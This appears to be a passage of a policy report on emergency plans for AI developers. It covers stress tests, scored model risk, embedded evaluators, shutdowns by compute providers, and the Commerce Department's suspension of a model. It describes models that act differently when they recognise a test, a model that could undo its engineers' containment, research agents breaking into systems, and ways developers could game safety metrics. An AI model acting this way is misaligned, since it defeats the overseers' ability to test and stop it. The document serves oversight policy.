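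The fallback is an older model, which 340 of the hospitals have already tested with their own software. Nobody knows yet whether the older model has the same fault, so the executive gives the testers an hour to look for obvious signs of it. They find none. By 8:30 the 340 hospitals have switched, and a notice on every screen names the replacement. The fallback entry saves more time than any other part of the plan, because testing an unfamiliar model with a hospital's software could take weeks. But an hour of testing can't rule out a subtle fault, so the executive is still taking a risk with patients.

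Of the other 60 hospitals, 45 return to manual checks at 9:00, when enough pharmacists are at work. The last 15 are short of pharmacists and ask to keep using the dangerous model until extra staff arrive at noon.

Suppose the executive's medical advisers estimate that cutting off these hospitals at 9:00 would cause two serious medication errors by noon. Leaving the model on would prevent those errors, but with probability *p* it would cause an incident that seriously harms 100 people.

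*Expected harm from waiting = 100 × p*

*Waiting is better only if 100 × p < 2, so p must be below 2 percent*

One morning of tests can't show whether the probability is 1 percent or 5 percent, and the estimate of two errors is also uncertain. Patients at the 15 hospitals would bear most of the harm from a cut-off, while the larger incident might hurt people elsewhere. The plan can specify who makes this decision and whom she has to consult, though it can't specify the right answer in advance. It can also set a default, such as ending all access at 9:15 unless she decides otherwise, so that a delay doesn't keep the model running by accident.

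A 48-hour reporting deadline would probably expire early on Thursday. By then the developer could report what it had switched off and which hospitals had lost service, but it probably couldn't explain why the agents had broken in. Deciding when to restart the model could take weeks, and the 60 hospitals without a tested fallback would press for an early date.

### Keeping the plan usable

A developer could easily have a plan for a model it no longer uses. Mehta proposes reviewing the format of the incident reports in his system at least once a year, with a faster route for urgent changes. A yearly update would be too slow for a list of permissions or copies of the weights. The developer could keep a few pages on each model and refuse to release a model until its pages are complete. The list of decision-makers and the arrangements for reserve money could be updated less often.

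Anthropic's letter proposed that developers report on their models' risks at least every six months, and that the reports include internal models substantially more capable than the public ones. A living will also needs to cover these internal models, because a company's most capable model may be one that no customer has used.

A developer could also keep its plan up to date and still be unable to carry it out. California's advisers would require developers to show that they can shut down their models, according to Jefferson Public Radio. In its letter, OpenAI proposes separating a yearly audit of whether a company follows its own rules from technical checks of whether its safeguards work. In the invented case, an audit could confirm that the list of hospitals was complete, but only a technical test would reveal that some of them could still reach the model after the developer had revoked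 their access.

Drills could provide that test. Mehta would have one team attack a developer's systems while another defends them. The drill would measure how quickly the defenders assess the problem, how long the attackers stay inside and how widely the fixes spread. These figures would be harder to embellish than a written plan, as long as the developer didn't choose an easy exercise or a friendly examiner.

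The second risk is real. Rif Saurous, of the evaluation organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The state's advisers suggest that officials could assign evaluators to developers instead of letting developers hire their own. An assigned evaluator could also change the test scenario without warning, as bank regulators did when they tested Citigroup. In the hospital case, the evaluator might announce at 7:00 that the older model has the same fault and that the executive who should decide is on a plane.

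## Could regulators stress-test AI developers?

A regulator who wanted to run surprise tests on every developer would first have to decide what to measure. For AI, "stress test" can mean at least three things. In a model test, evaluators examine what a model can do and how it behaves. In a response test, they check whether a company can detect a failure and stop it. In a sector test, officials work out how trouble at one company would spread to others.

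### Models, companies and the whole sector

The major developers already test their models before release and let outsiders run some of the tests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes requiring outside tests of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Evaluators would look for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

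Testing what a model can do is more like inspecting a bank's loans than stress-testing the bank. It can show that a model could help somebody break into a power company, but not whether the developer would notice and cut that person off. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported.

Response tests are the closest match to a bank stress test. Just as the Federal Reserve invents a recession to test a bank's capital, an AI regulator could invent an attack to test a developer's defences. In the summer of 2026, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found gaps that OpenAI says it has fixed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

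A regulator could use time in such a test where a bank regulator uses capital:

*Margin = time the attacker needs − time to detect the attack − time to stop it*

Suppose a regulator tests whether a developer could stop a thief who needs ten hours to copy a model's weights out of a data centre. On an ordinary afternoon, staff notice the theft after one hour and cut off the thief two hours later, with seven hours to spare. The regulator then repeats the test for a holiday weekend with the main monitoring tool switched off. This time staff take eight hours to notice and another five to respond, so they are three hours too late. The regulator could require the developer to limit how fast data can leave the data centre, which would give staff more time, much as extra capital lets a bank absorb more losses.

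To test a developer's risk of insolvency, a regulator could copy the bank test almost unchanged. A developer with $60 billion in cash, $70 billion in yearly revenue and $90 billion in yearly costs that it cannot quickly cut could operate for three years without new money. If a price war halved its revenue, it would lose $55 billion a year and run out of cash in about 13 months. The regulator might then ask for a larger cash reserve or for compute contracts that are easier to cancel.

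Sector-wide tests hardly exist for AI, and even the Federal Reserve's test leaves out contagion between banks. Mehta wants a government coordinator to collect reports from all the leading developers and look for patterns that no single company could see. One warning sign would be a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, that works on models from two or more developers within the same reporting period. Another would be several developers crossing a danger threshold at about the same time.

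To calculate how a failure would spread, officials would need to know how heavily AI developers rely on the same data, cloud providers and software. Mehta acknowledges that these measurements "do not yet exist" and that bank regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure the connections between large banks.

### Three numbers for one model

His proposals for individual models are more concrete. He would calculate three numbers for each model a developer uses internally, and use them to decide which safeguards the model needs. These numbers are more like a bank's risk-weighted assets, which also measure how much risk a firm is taking, than like a stress test result.

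Effective compute at risk, or ECAR, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

*ECAR = C × A × R*

*C* is the effective computing power used to train the model, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). *A* is autonomy, which runs from 0 for a model that cannot act on its own to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* is reach, the share of other systems and users that the model could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model.

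Cumulative red-team hours, or CRTH, measure how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave, which is known as red-teaming. Each expert's hours count for more if the expert is independent of the developer and has good access to the model:

*CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)*

Both weights have a maximum of 1. An expert who can examine the model's internal workings gets an access weight of 1.0, while one who can only send it requests gets 0.2.

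The alignment robustness score, or ARS, also runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model behaves safely when people try to trick it, during long tasks, or when conditions differ from its training. Mehta lists behaviours to measure, such as refusing dangerous requests and using tools with restraint, but gives no formula for combining the results.

He works through the example of an invented model, "Model X", which about 400 researchers use inside a large developer. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It scores 0.70 for autonomy because it has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot release code by itself. It scores only 0.15 for reach, although it writes code into an automated pipeline that feeds the company's public products.

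*ECAR = 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵*

The developer has not fully disclosed which tools the model can use, so the true autonomy score could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, which double ECAR to about 6.4 × 10²⁵. This puts Model X in the strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10²⁵.

The purpose is to discourage secrecy, and Mehta attributes Model X's place in the top tier to the developer's partial disclosure. But fully disclosing the model's tools would not be enough to move it to a lower tier, because even if the developer proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the upper value for reach would still put ECAR at 5.25 × 10²⁵. The developer would also have to resolve the uncertainty about reach.

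Three groups have red-teamed Model X:

| Evaluator | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A model in the top tier needs 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. With its present access, the government institute would have to work another 1,030 hours to close the gap, but only 412 if the developer let it examine the model's internal workings. A developer in a hurry would therefore have a reason to give outsiders better access.

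Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the required 0.75. It consistently refuses dangerous requests made in single prompts but becomes less reliable during long tasks.

The developer would have to cut the model's connection to the pipeline until an independent auditor had examined it. It would also have to let the model write only to other systems on an approved list, give it no new users or tools, and have independent evaluators retest it before anyone reconsidered its tier. These restrictions take the place of a bank's capital buffer, but they are less flexible. Capital absorbs losses whether they come from bad loans, fraud or a market crash, whereas cutting off the pipeline prevents only harm that would have travelled through it.

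Mehta would base the ordinary requirements on recent measurements covering a few weeks to a few quarters. If a model crossed a danger threshold in an evaluation, the requirements would tighten immediately. They would also tighten for all developers when the whole sector was advancing quickly, much as the Federal Reserve assumes a steeper downturn in its stress tests when the economy is strong.

All of this is still a proposal. The paper contains no experiments, its weights and thresholds are illustrative, and Mehta lists a pilot at a single developer as future work.

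### How a developer could game the numbers

Large banks may use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, and they have often chosen assumptions that made the total look small. The latest Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, set an "output floor" that prevents a bank from using a figure below 72.5 percent of what a standard method gives. If the standard method gives $200 billion and the bank's model gives $120 billion, the bank has to use $145 billion.

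Mehta proposes something similar for ECAR. Regulators would publish a standard table for scoring autonomy and reach, so that any trained evaluator would give a model the same score. Developers would disclose both the standard score and their own, and outside auditors could check the scores, with penalties for serious misreporting.

Mehta does not choose a percentage for AI, and banking's 72.5 percent floor would not work well in his own example. If the standard ECAR for Model X were 6.4 × 10²⁵, the developer could report as little as 4.6 × 10²⁵, which is below the top tier. A slightly lower ECAR could free a model from several restrictions at once, whereas a bank that slightly reduces its risk-weighted assets needs only slightly less capital. Regulators would have to use the standard figure near the boundary or increase the safeguards gradually, which Mehta recommends elsewhere.

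The robustness score is easier to manipulate, because somebody has to decide how much each kind of test counts. Suppose Model X behaves safely in 90 percent of the single-prompt tests and 34 percent of the long tasks. If both count equally, it scores 0.62 and fails. If the single-prompt tests make up three quarters of the score, the same model scores 0.76 and passes. A regulator should set these weights before seeing the results.

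A developer could also add red-team hours easily by having its own staff repeat attacks that have already failed. At an independence weight of 0.3, about 1,370 more hours would close the gap for Model X. Mehta would discount repeated work, but someone would have to judge whether an attack is new.

ECAR also has weaknesses that do not depend on cheating. One is that the autonomy score compares a model with the most autonomous system in the industry. If a competitor built a system twice as autonomous, Model X's score would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its ECAR would halve, although the model would be just as dangerous as before. Tightening the requirements for the whole sector might offset this, but only if officials noticed the problem.

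Reach is also hard to know before something goes wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have scored very low on reach if judged by where they were supposed to operate. Mehta would set a minimum reach score for the most capable models, so that isolation never makes one look harmless, and would recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed.

### Measuring a company's response

Exercises would avoid some of these problems, because evaluators would watch what a company does instead of estimating what its model might do. Mehta suggests three scenarios: an insider tries to steal a model or data through a developer's own AI agent, attackers tamper with the software or data used in training, and capabilities jump suddenly at several developers. Evaluators would measure how quickly defenders assess a problem, how long attackers stay in the system and how widely fixes spread. They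 would also judge how well companies disclose what happened.

These measurements depend on when the clock starts. If an examiner had started it only when somebody filed a report, the results would have left out most of OpenAI's nine-day delay in linking the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Measuring how long the attackers stayed inside would include that delay.

The share of developers that have adopted a fix can be misleading too. Suppose officials warn five developers about a flaw in a tool they all use, and three fix it within two days. Adoption is 60 percent, but if the other two developers serve most of the industry's customers, most customers are still exposed. A regulator would do better to count the users or critical services that a fix protects.

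Mehta also wants to compare companies that follow his system with companies that respond as they do now. This would test his ideas more fairly than another round of expert opinion. The two groups would need different staff, because people who have already seen a scenario will respond faster the second time. Even then, a handful of exercises at a few companies could reveal only large differences.

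He would use the results to adjust each model's safeguards, which raises the same dispute as bank stress tests over how much firms should know in advance. If a slow response led to expensive restrictions, developers would rehearse whatever scenario they expected. A regulator could keep the date and scenario secret but publish how it measures a response, so that developers can challenge unfair results.

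### Evaluators who work inside the company

Even a surprise exercise tests a developer on only one day. Suppose engineers switch off a monitoring system in March because it slows down training, then switch it back on before an exercise in December. The examiners may never find out, and they would also miss any model the developer trained and replaced in between. An embedded evaluator is more likely to notice both.

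In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of embedded evaluators permanent access similar to its employees'. The team would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the company's training methods as well as its finished models. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

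Amodei cited banking as a precedent because bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he again compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he made such evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and question employees directly. Visiting reviewers mostly depend on what the company has written down. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied heavily on unpublished internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR saw some of that evidence, but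 an embedded evaluator could also ask staff about what the survey had left out.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information before publication. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

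Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest of three levels of access. Evaluators at that level investigate a narrow topic and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after its current review.

OpenAI has started with a more limited arrangement. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, and whether monitoring a model's reasoning would reveal it. They will also look for this behaviour in OpenAI's own use of the models.

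Apollo can publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, but not everything it hears. If an employee tells Apollo's evaluators about a problem, the evaluators can report it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This protects OpenAI from office rumours, but it also weakens one of the main advantages of having evaluators inside the company, because the most useful information may be something an employee knows and the company has not recorded. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

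thezvi welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi extends the criticism to Anthropic, and attributes the restrictions partly to the companies' desire to protect their intellectual property. The concern is legitimate, since an evaluator may later work for a competitor, but information about how a company trains its models may also be what an evaluator needs to judge their risks.

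### How far the comparison with bank examiners goes

Anthropic concedes that the comparison with bank examiners is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. One difference is the size of the team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of rotating resident examiners, and that METR's staff could spend most of their time reading internal documents. He may be right about a full audit, but six people can still examine a few important safeguards closely, as long as nobody treats their silence on the rest as approval.

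The evaluators' legal position differs even more. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR and Apollo work under agreements with the companies they assess, and the strongest action they can take is to publish their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who is too critical may not get another contract. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund them. Developers could pay into a common fund that officials use to hire and assign evaluators, an arrangement like the one California has suggested.

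Public funding would not stop evaluators from growing too close to the people they work with. Mehta notes that researchers have extensively documented regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. An evaluator who shares an office with a developer's engineers may start to accept their explanations or hope for a job at the company. He recommends a waiting period before officials can join a developer, disclosure of private meetings, and enough technical expertise within government to check a company's claims.

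Rotating the evaluators would help too, as it does at banks, but new people need time to learn how a company works. On a four-month project like Apollo's, they might leave just as they were becoming useful. A regulator could replace part of the team each year, so that it always includes both people who know the systems and people who are new to them.

Access also does not guarantee that regulators will act on what they learn. The FDIC had SVB on its watch list for months and was still not ready when the bank failed. An embedded evaluator who finds a disabled safeguard needs to know whom to tell, how soon the company must respond, and what happens if the company does nothing.

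A network of embedded evaluators could eventually help with sector tests. METR has a team at Anthropic and is one of the four organisations assessing OpenAI, so it may learn about weaknesses at two leading developers. But the Anthropic team works separately, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic. This separation protects trade secrets, but it could prevent METR from noticing a fault that both developers share. A regulator could let embedded evaluators report faults confidentially to the kind of coordinator that Mehta proposes, which could compare the reports without showing one developer's information to another.

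## What would compute providers have to plan?

Rival developers often rent computing power from the same companies, so a failure at one provider could stop several developers' models at once. A provider therefore needs a plan for its own failure, and it might also need one for stopping a customer's model when the customer can't or won't. European and British regulators already make some cloud companies prepare for failures that would disrupt banks, while plans for stopping a dangerous model exist mainly as proposals.

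### Fourteen hours in October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a serious failure at its northern Virginia data centres late on 19 October 2025, when it was already Monday morning in Europe. It began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Two copies of an automatic program were updating the database's internet address records. One copy was running late and replaced the new records with old ones. The other then deleted the old records in a routine clean-up, leaving the database with no address, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

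Engineers restored the address in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. Meanwhile, the system that manages AWS's servers had lost track of many of them. It tried to register them all again and became so overloaded that registrations expired before it could finish them. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Its engineers tried several fixes before they limited new requests and restarted parts of the system.

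The AWS outage took down the messaging service Signal for hours, along with some of Amazon's own streaming services, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). It also affected numerous financial firms. *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the outage as evidence that British finance depends heavily on a few suppliers.

Servers that were already running stayed healthy, but customers who tried to start new ones got error messages, some of which read "insufficient capacity" even though the machines were there. A developer that planned to start a fallback model on spare servers in that region would probably have failed, while one that kept the fallback running all the time would have had a better chance. Customers also couldn't open support cases for almost three hours because a faulty account check locked them out. A provider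 needs a way to talk to customers that does not run on its own cloud.

The same failure could have interfered with an emergency shutdown. Many customers had trouble signing in to AWS's control panel for about an hour and a half. AWS also explains that servers it had lost track of needed to register again before their status could change, and AWS did not finish registering them until 5:28 a.m. A developer trying to stop a dangerous model by turning off its servers might have waited hours while the model kept running.

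### Which half to serve

Suppose a developer needs 100 units of computing power and gets 60 from one provider, 30 from a second and 10 from a third. It keeps its servers 80 percent busy at each provider, so it has 125 units of capacity in total.

| Provider lost | Capacity left | Work it can't run |
|---|---|---|
| Largest (75 units of capacity) | 50 | 50 |
| Middle (37.5 units) | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| Smallest (12.5 units) | 112.5 | 0 |

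If the largest provider fails, the developer can serve only half of its load and must decide in advance which half. The two remaining providers are already running 40 units of work, so only 10 units are free. If hospitals need 20 units, all of which ran on the largest provider, the developer has to cut off 10 units of other customers' work to make room.

Buying enough spare capacity to avoid this choice would be expensive, because the developer would need 250 units in total, divided in the same proportions, and 60 percent of them would be idle on a normal day. Dividing the existing 125 units equally among the three providers would cost much less, and the developer could still run 83 units of work after losing any one provider.

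The developer could also stop its research. Serving customers accounted for only about 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026. If the load in this example were split the same way, 50 units would be enough to serve every customer. But the developer would have to put a copy of the weights at each provider beforehand and, if the providers use different chips, get the model working on each kind.

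The provider faces a similar choice when it recovers, because every customer wants to restart at once. In one part of its cloud, AWS delayed background tasks in favour of programs that needed an immediate answer. That rule is sensible, but it gives a hospital checking a prescription the same priority as somebody playing a game. Customers could label their critical work in advance, although most would be tempted to label everything critical unless somebody checked the labels or charged extra for them.

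### What Europe and Britain already require

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025 and requires them to keep a register of their technology contracts. Three European financial regulators used the registers to look for suppliers that many important firms rely on and could not easily replace, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. On 18 November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025).

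On the same day, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services. Cloudflare was not on the list. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) notes that some companies left off the list arguably meet the criteria. It suggests that regulators could watch suppliers further down the chain by checking how the designated companies choose subcontractors.

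Britain's Treasury designated its first critical third parties in July 2026. The Bank of England, its supervisory arm and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have jointly overseen these units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle since 13 July, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

| | EU (DORA) | UK (critical third parties) |
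|---|---|---|
| Designated so far | 19 companies | 4 companies |
| Incidents | Financial firms report major ones, and suppliers must help them respond | Suppliers report major ones and keep a plan for handling them |
| Exit | Financial firms write and test plans for leaving a supplier of critical services | Suppliers prepare for a service to end, including the return of customers' data |
| Testing | Financial firms test critical systems every year, and suppliers may have to take part | Suppliers test their own resilience and assess themselves regularly |
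| Main powers | Inspections, recommendations, and fines for withholding information | Binding rules that regulators can enforce |

The European rules require the bank to do most of the planning, while the British rules require more of it from the supplier. An AI regulator would need both approaches. A hospital can test whether its staff can switch to another model, but only AWS can test whether it knows how to restart its server management system. AWS said after the outage that it was building tests for this recovery.

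Both regimes apply only to finance, however. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says oversight covers only a supplier's systemic services to the financial sector. If the same AWS failure stops a bank's payments and a hospital's AI model, regulators can ask only about the payments. Mehta suggests designating "systemically important" AI laboratories partly because of how much computing power they concentrate, but this would not cover a company that only rents out servers.

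The European registers could be a model for filling this gap. If hospitals and power companies listed the AI services they could not do without, and AI developers listed the providers behind each service, officials could see how many critical services depend on one data centre.

A provider could also fail by running out of money. Amazon is unlikely to, but some smaller companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres for one or two developers. Their servers would still work after a bankruptcy filing, as long as someone paid for electricity and staff. The British exit rules come closest to dealing with this, because they require a supplier to prepare for its service to end. A provider to AI developers could hold a reserve to keep serving critical customers while they moved to another provider, much as banks do for their critical services.

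### Stopping a customer's model

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and relatively few companies own that many. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should therefore regulate AI developers partly through their compute providers. Governments already use private companies in this way when they require banks to look for money laundering and airlines to refuse certain passengers. Compute providers would help protect model weights, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify some of what customers report, and cut off customers who break the rules. In one of the paper's examples, a provider disables an AI system that spreads like a computer worm.

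In a crisis, the provider's main advantage is that its controls are outside the developer's systems. If a model has the passwords of the developer's engineers, it may be able to undo whatever they do, but the provider can still disconnect the servers running it. California's advisers want companies to build kill switches that their own AIs can't compromise, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. A switch at the provider might be one way to do that. The provider may also be the only company able to stop a thief who rents its servers to run stolen weights, because the developer can't control the thief's account.

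OpenAI's letter to California applied a similar idea to emergencies by dividing shutdown duties according to what each company controls, as iXBT reported. In the case of the model that checks hospital prescriptions, the duties might divide like this:

| Company | What it controls | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, permissions and research agents | Isolate agents, stop training or withdraw the model |
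| Compute provider | Servers and network connections | Disconnect servers, block new ones and keep the records |
| Hospital software company | The model's link to patient records | Cut the link and switch to the fallback |

This is fair, since nobody has a duty they can't carry out. But each company may wait for another to act first. A software company might assume that the developer will withdraw the model, while the developer hopes that cutting the link to patient records will be enough. A joint plan could set a time limit. For example, the provider could disconnect the developer's agents if the developer has not isolated them within 30 minutes of a confirmed alert. California's advisers want developers to prepare containment protocols with cloud providers, and these could include such a limit.

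Using several providers helps a developer survive an outage but makes a shutdown harder, because each provider may hold a copy of the weights and the developer has to stop the model at all of them. The developer's software may also move work to a second provider automatically whenever the first stops responding. If the first provider disconnects a dangerous model, that software will restart it at the second, just as it would in an outage. The plan therefore has to include turning off automatic transfers before anyone disconnects a server, and the providers have to practise this together.

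### What a provider can see

Providers know who pays for their servers, how many chips each customer uses and roughly how heavily. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and to measure how much computing power the customer uses. Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider can't currently confirm what data went into a model or whether anyone ran a particular safety test.

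This would be enough for some rules but not others. California's advisers want the state to be able to cap how much computing power a company devotes to AI systems that do AI research. A provider could report that a developer had used 20,000 chips for a month, but it probably couldn't tell whether the models on those chips were doing AI research or answering customers' questions, since both involve running a finished model. A stolen model would be even harder to notice, because running one copy takes far fewer chips than training it did, and the thief might look like any other business.

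Providers could learn more by inspecting customers' data, but a hospital has good reasons not to let a cloud company read patient records, and a developer would not want a competitor to study its model. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove specific facts about their work without revealing the rest. The technique needs more research, and it would depend on customers' cooperation, so it would not help with a thief who refused to take part.

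The paper's main American example also lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Under that order, the government had begun to require providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. Even if the United States restored such rules, customers could move to providers in countries without them, so Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential.

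### Shutting down the wrong model

Poor visibility makes it dangerous for providers to act alone. Suppose a provider's software checks 10,000 large jobs a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones. It would raise about 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If one job a year is dangerous, nearly every automatic shutdown would stop a harmless job, possibly one run by a hospital.

Before disconnecting a whole model, a provider could telephone the developer, stop the suspicious job from starting new servers, or block its outgoing connections while the developer investigates. It would disconnect the model on its own judgement only in extreme cases, such as software visibly attacking other customers. Otherwise it would wait for the developer's request or an official order. A criminal could fake either, so the provider should confirm it by calling a contact it has verified in advance.

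Under California's proposal, a shutdown order would take effect immediately, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News. A compute provider that obeyed an order would need legal protection in case a court later overturned it. Without that protection, the provider might delay complying while its lawyers reviewed the order.

Commercial interests could also distort the decision. Some providers compete with the developers they supply and might be too quick to disconnect them. A provider might also be too slow to disconnect a customer that pays it billions of dollars a year. Requiring providers to record their evidence and explain each shutdown afterwards would make unjustified shutdowns easier to detect, but a failure to disconnect would be harder to detect because there would be no shutdown to examine.

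The hardest case is a developer that owns its data centres, as Google does. There is no outside provider for officials to call, and the executives who want to keep a model running may also control the staff who could disconnect it. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing power that a company supplies to itself, so that it could not avoid them by calling its use internal. Officials could then demand records and a separate shutdown team. But if the company's leaders told that team to leave the model on, nobody outside the company could disconnect it, and officials would have to compel the developer itself.

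## Who could order an AI developer to carry out its plan?

The US government has already compelled one developer to withdraw a model, without any agreed criteria for doing so. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

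### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The letter relied on export control law, under which Commerce can privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

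It is doubtful whether the law allows this. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order covered foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend those rules to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, which suggests that many members thought the existing rules did not cover it.

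A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. Such cases are hard to win because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from most of the usual court review of agency actions.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called this a step towards a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could write the same code.

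Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, said the decision rested on an evaluation of the model's risks. According to S&P Global, he attributed that kind of work to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the centre's staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of that period. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models that stayed on sale.

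Kessler also said that such a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. By contrast, officials need the votes of two boards and a decision by the Treasury secretary to take over a failing bank's parent company. Commerce could act alone against a model that, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), was available to hundreds of millions of people.

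On 26 June Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary standard for the industry.

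Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that it remained unclear which changes had satisfied Commerce, particularly on access by foreigners. Other developers therefore could not learn from the case what they would have to do. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks through informal negotiations, Ramzanali and Lenhart report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). Ball was therefore too pessimistic when he predicted that officials would keep refusing general releases until they had a safety standard.

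Even a short suspension is expensive. Ball notes that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 20 weeks, a 19-day suspension uses up about a seventh of it.

The case also shows why an order has to match what a developer can switch off. Commerce wanted to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate them from its other users, so a partial ban became a complete one. If developers had to file their containment plans with a regulator, officials would know beforehand whether a developer could restrict one country, one type of customer or one dangerous ability, and could then order a specific step in the plan.

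### Who can stop a model, and how

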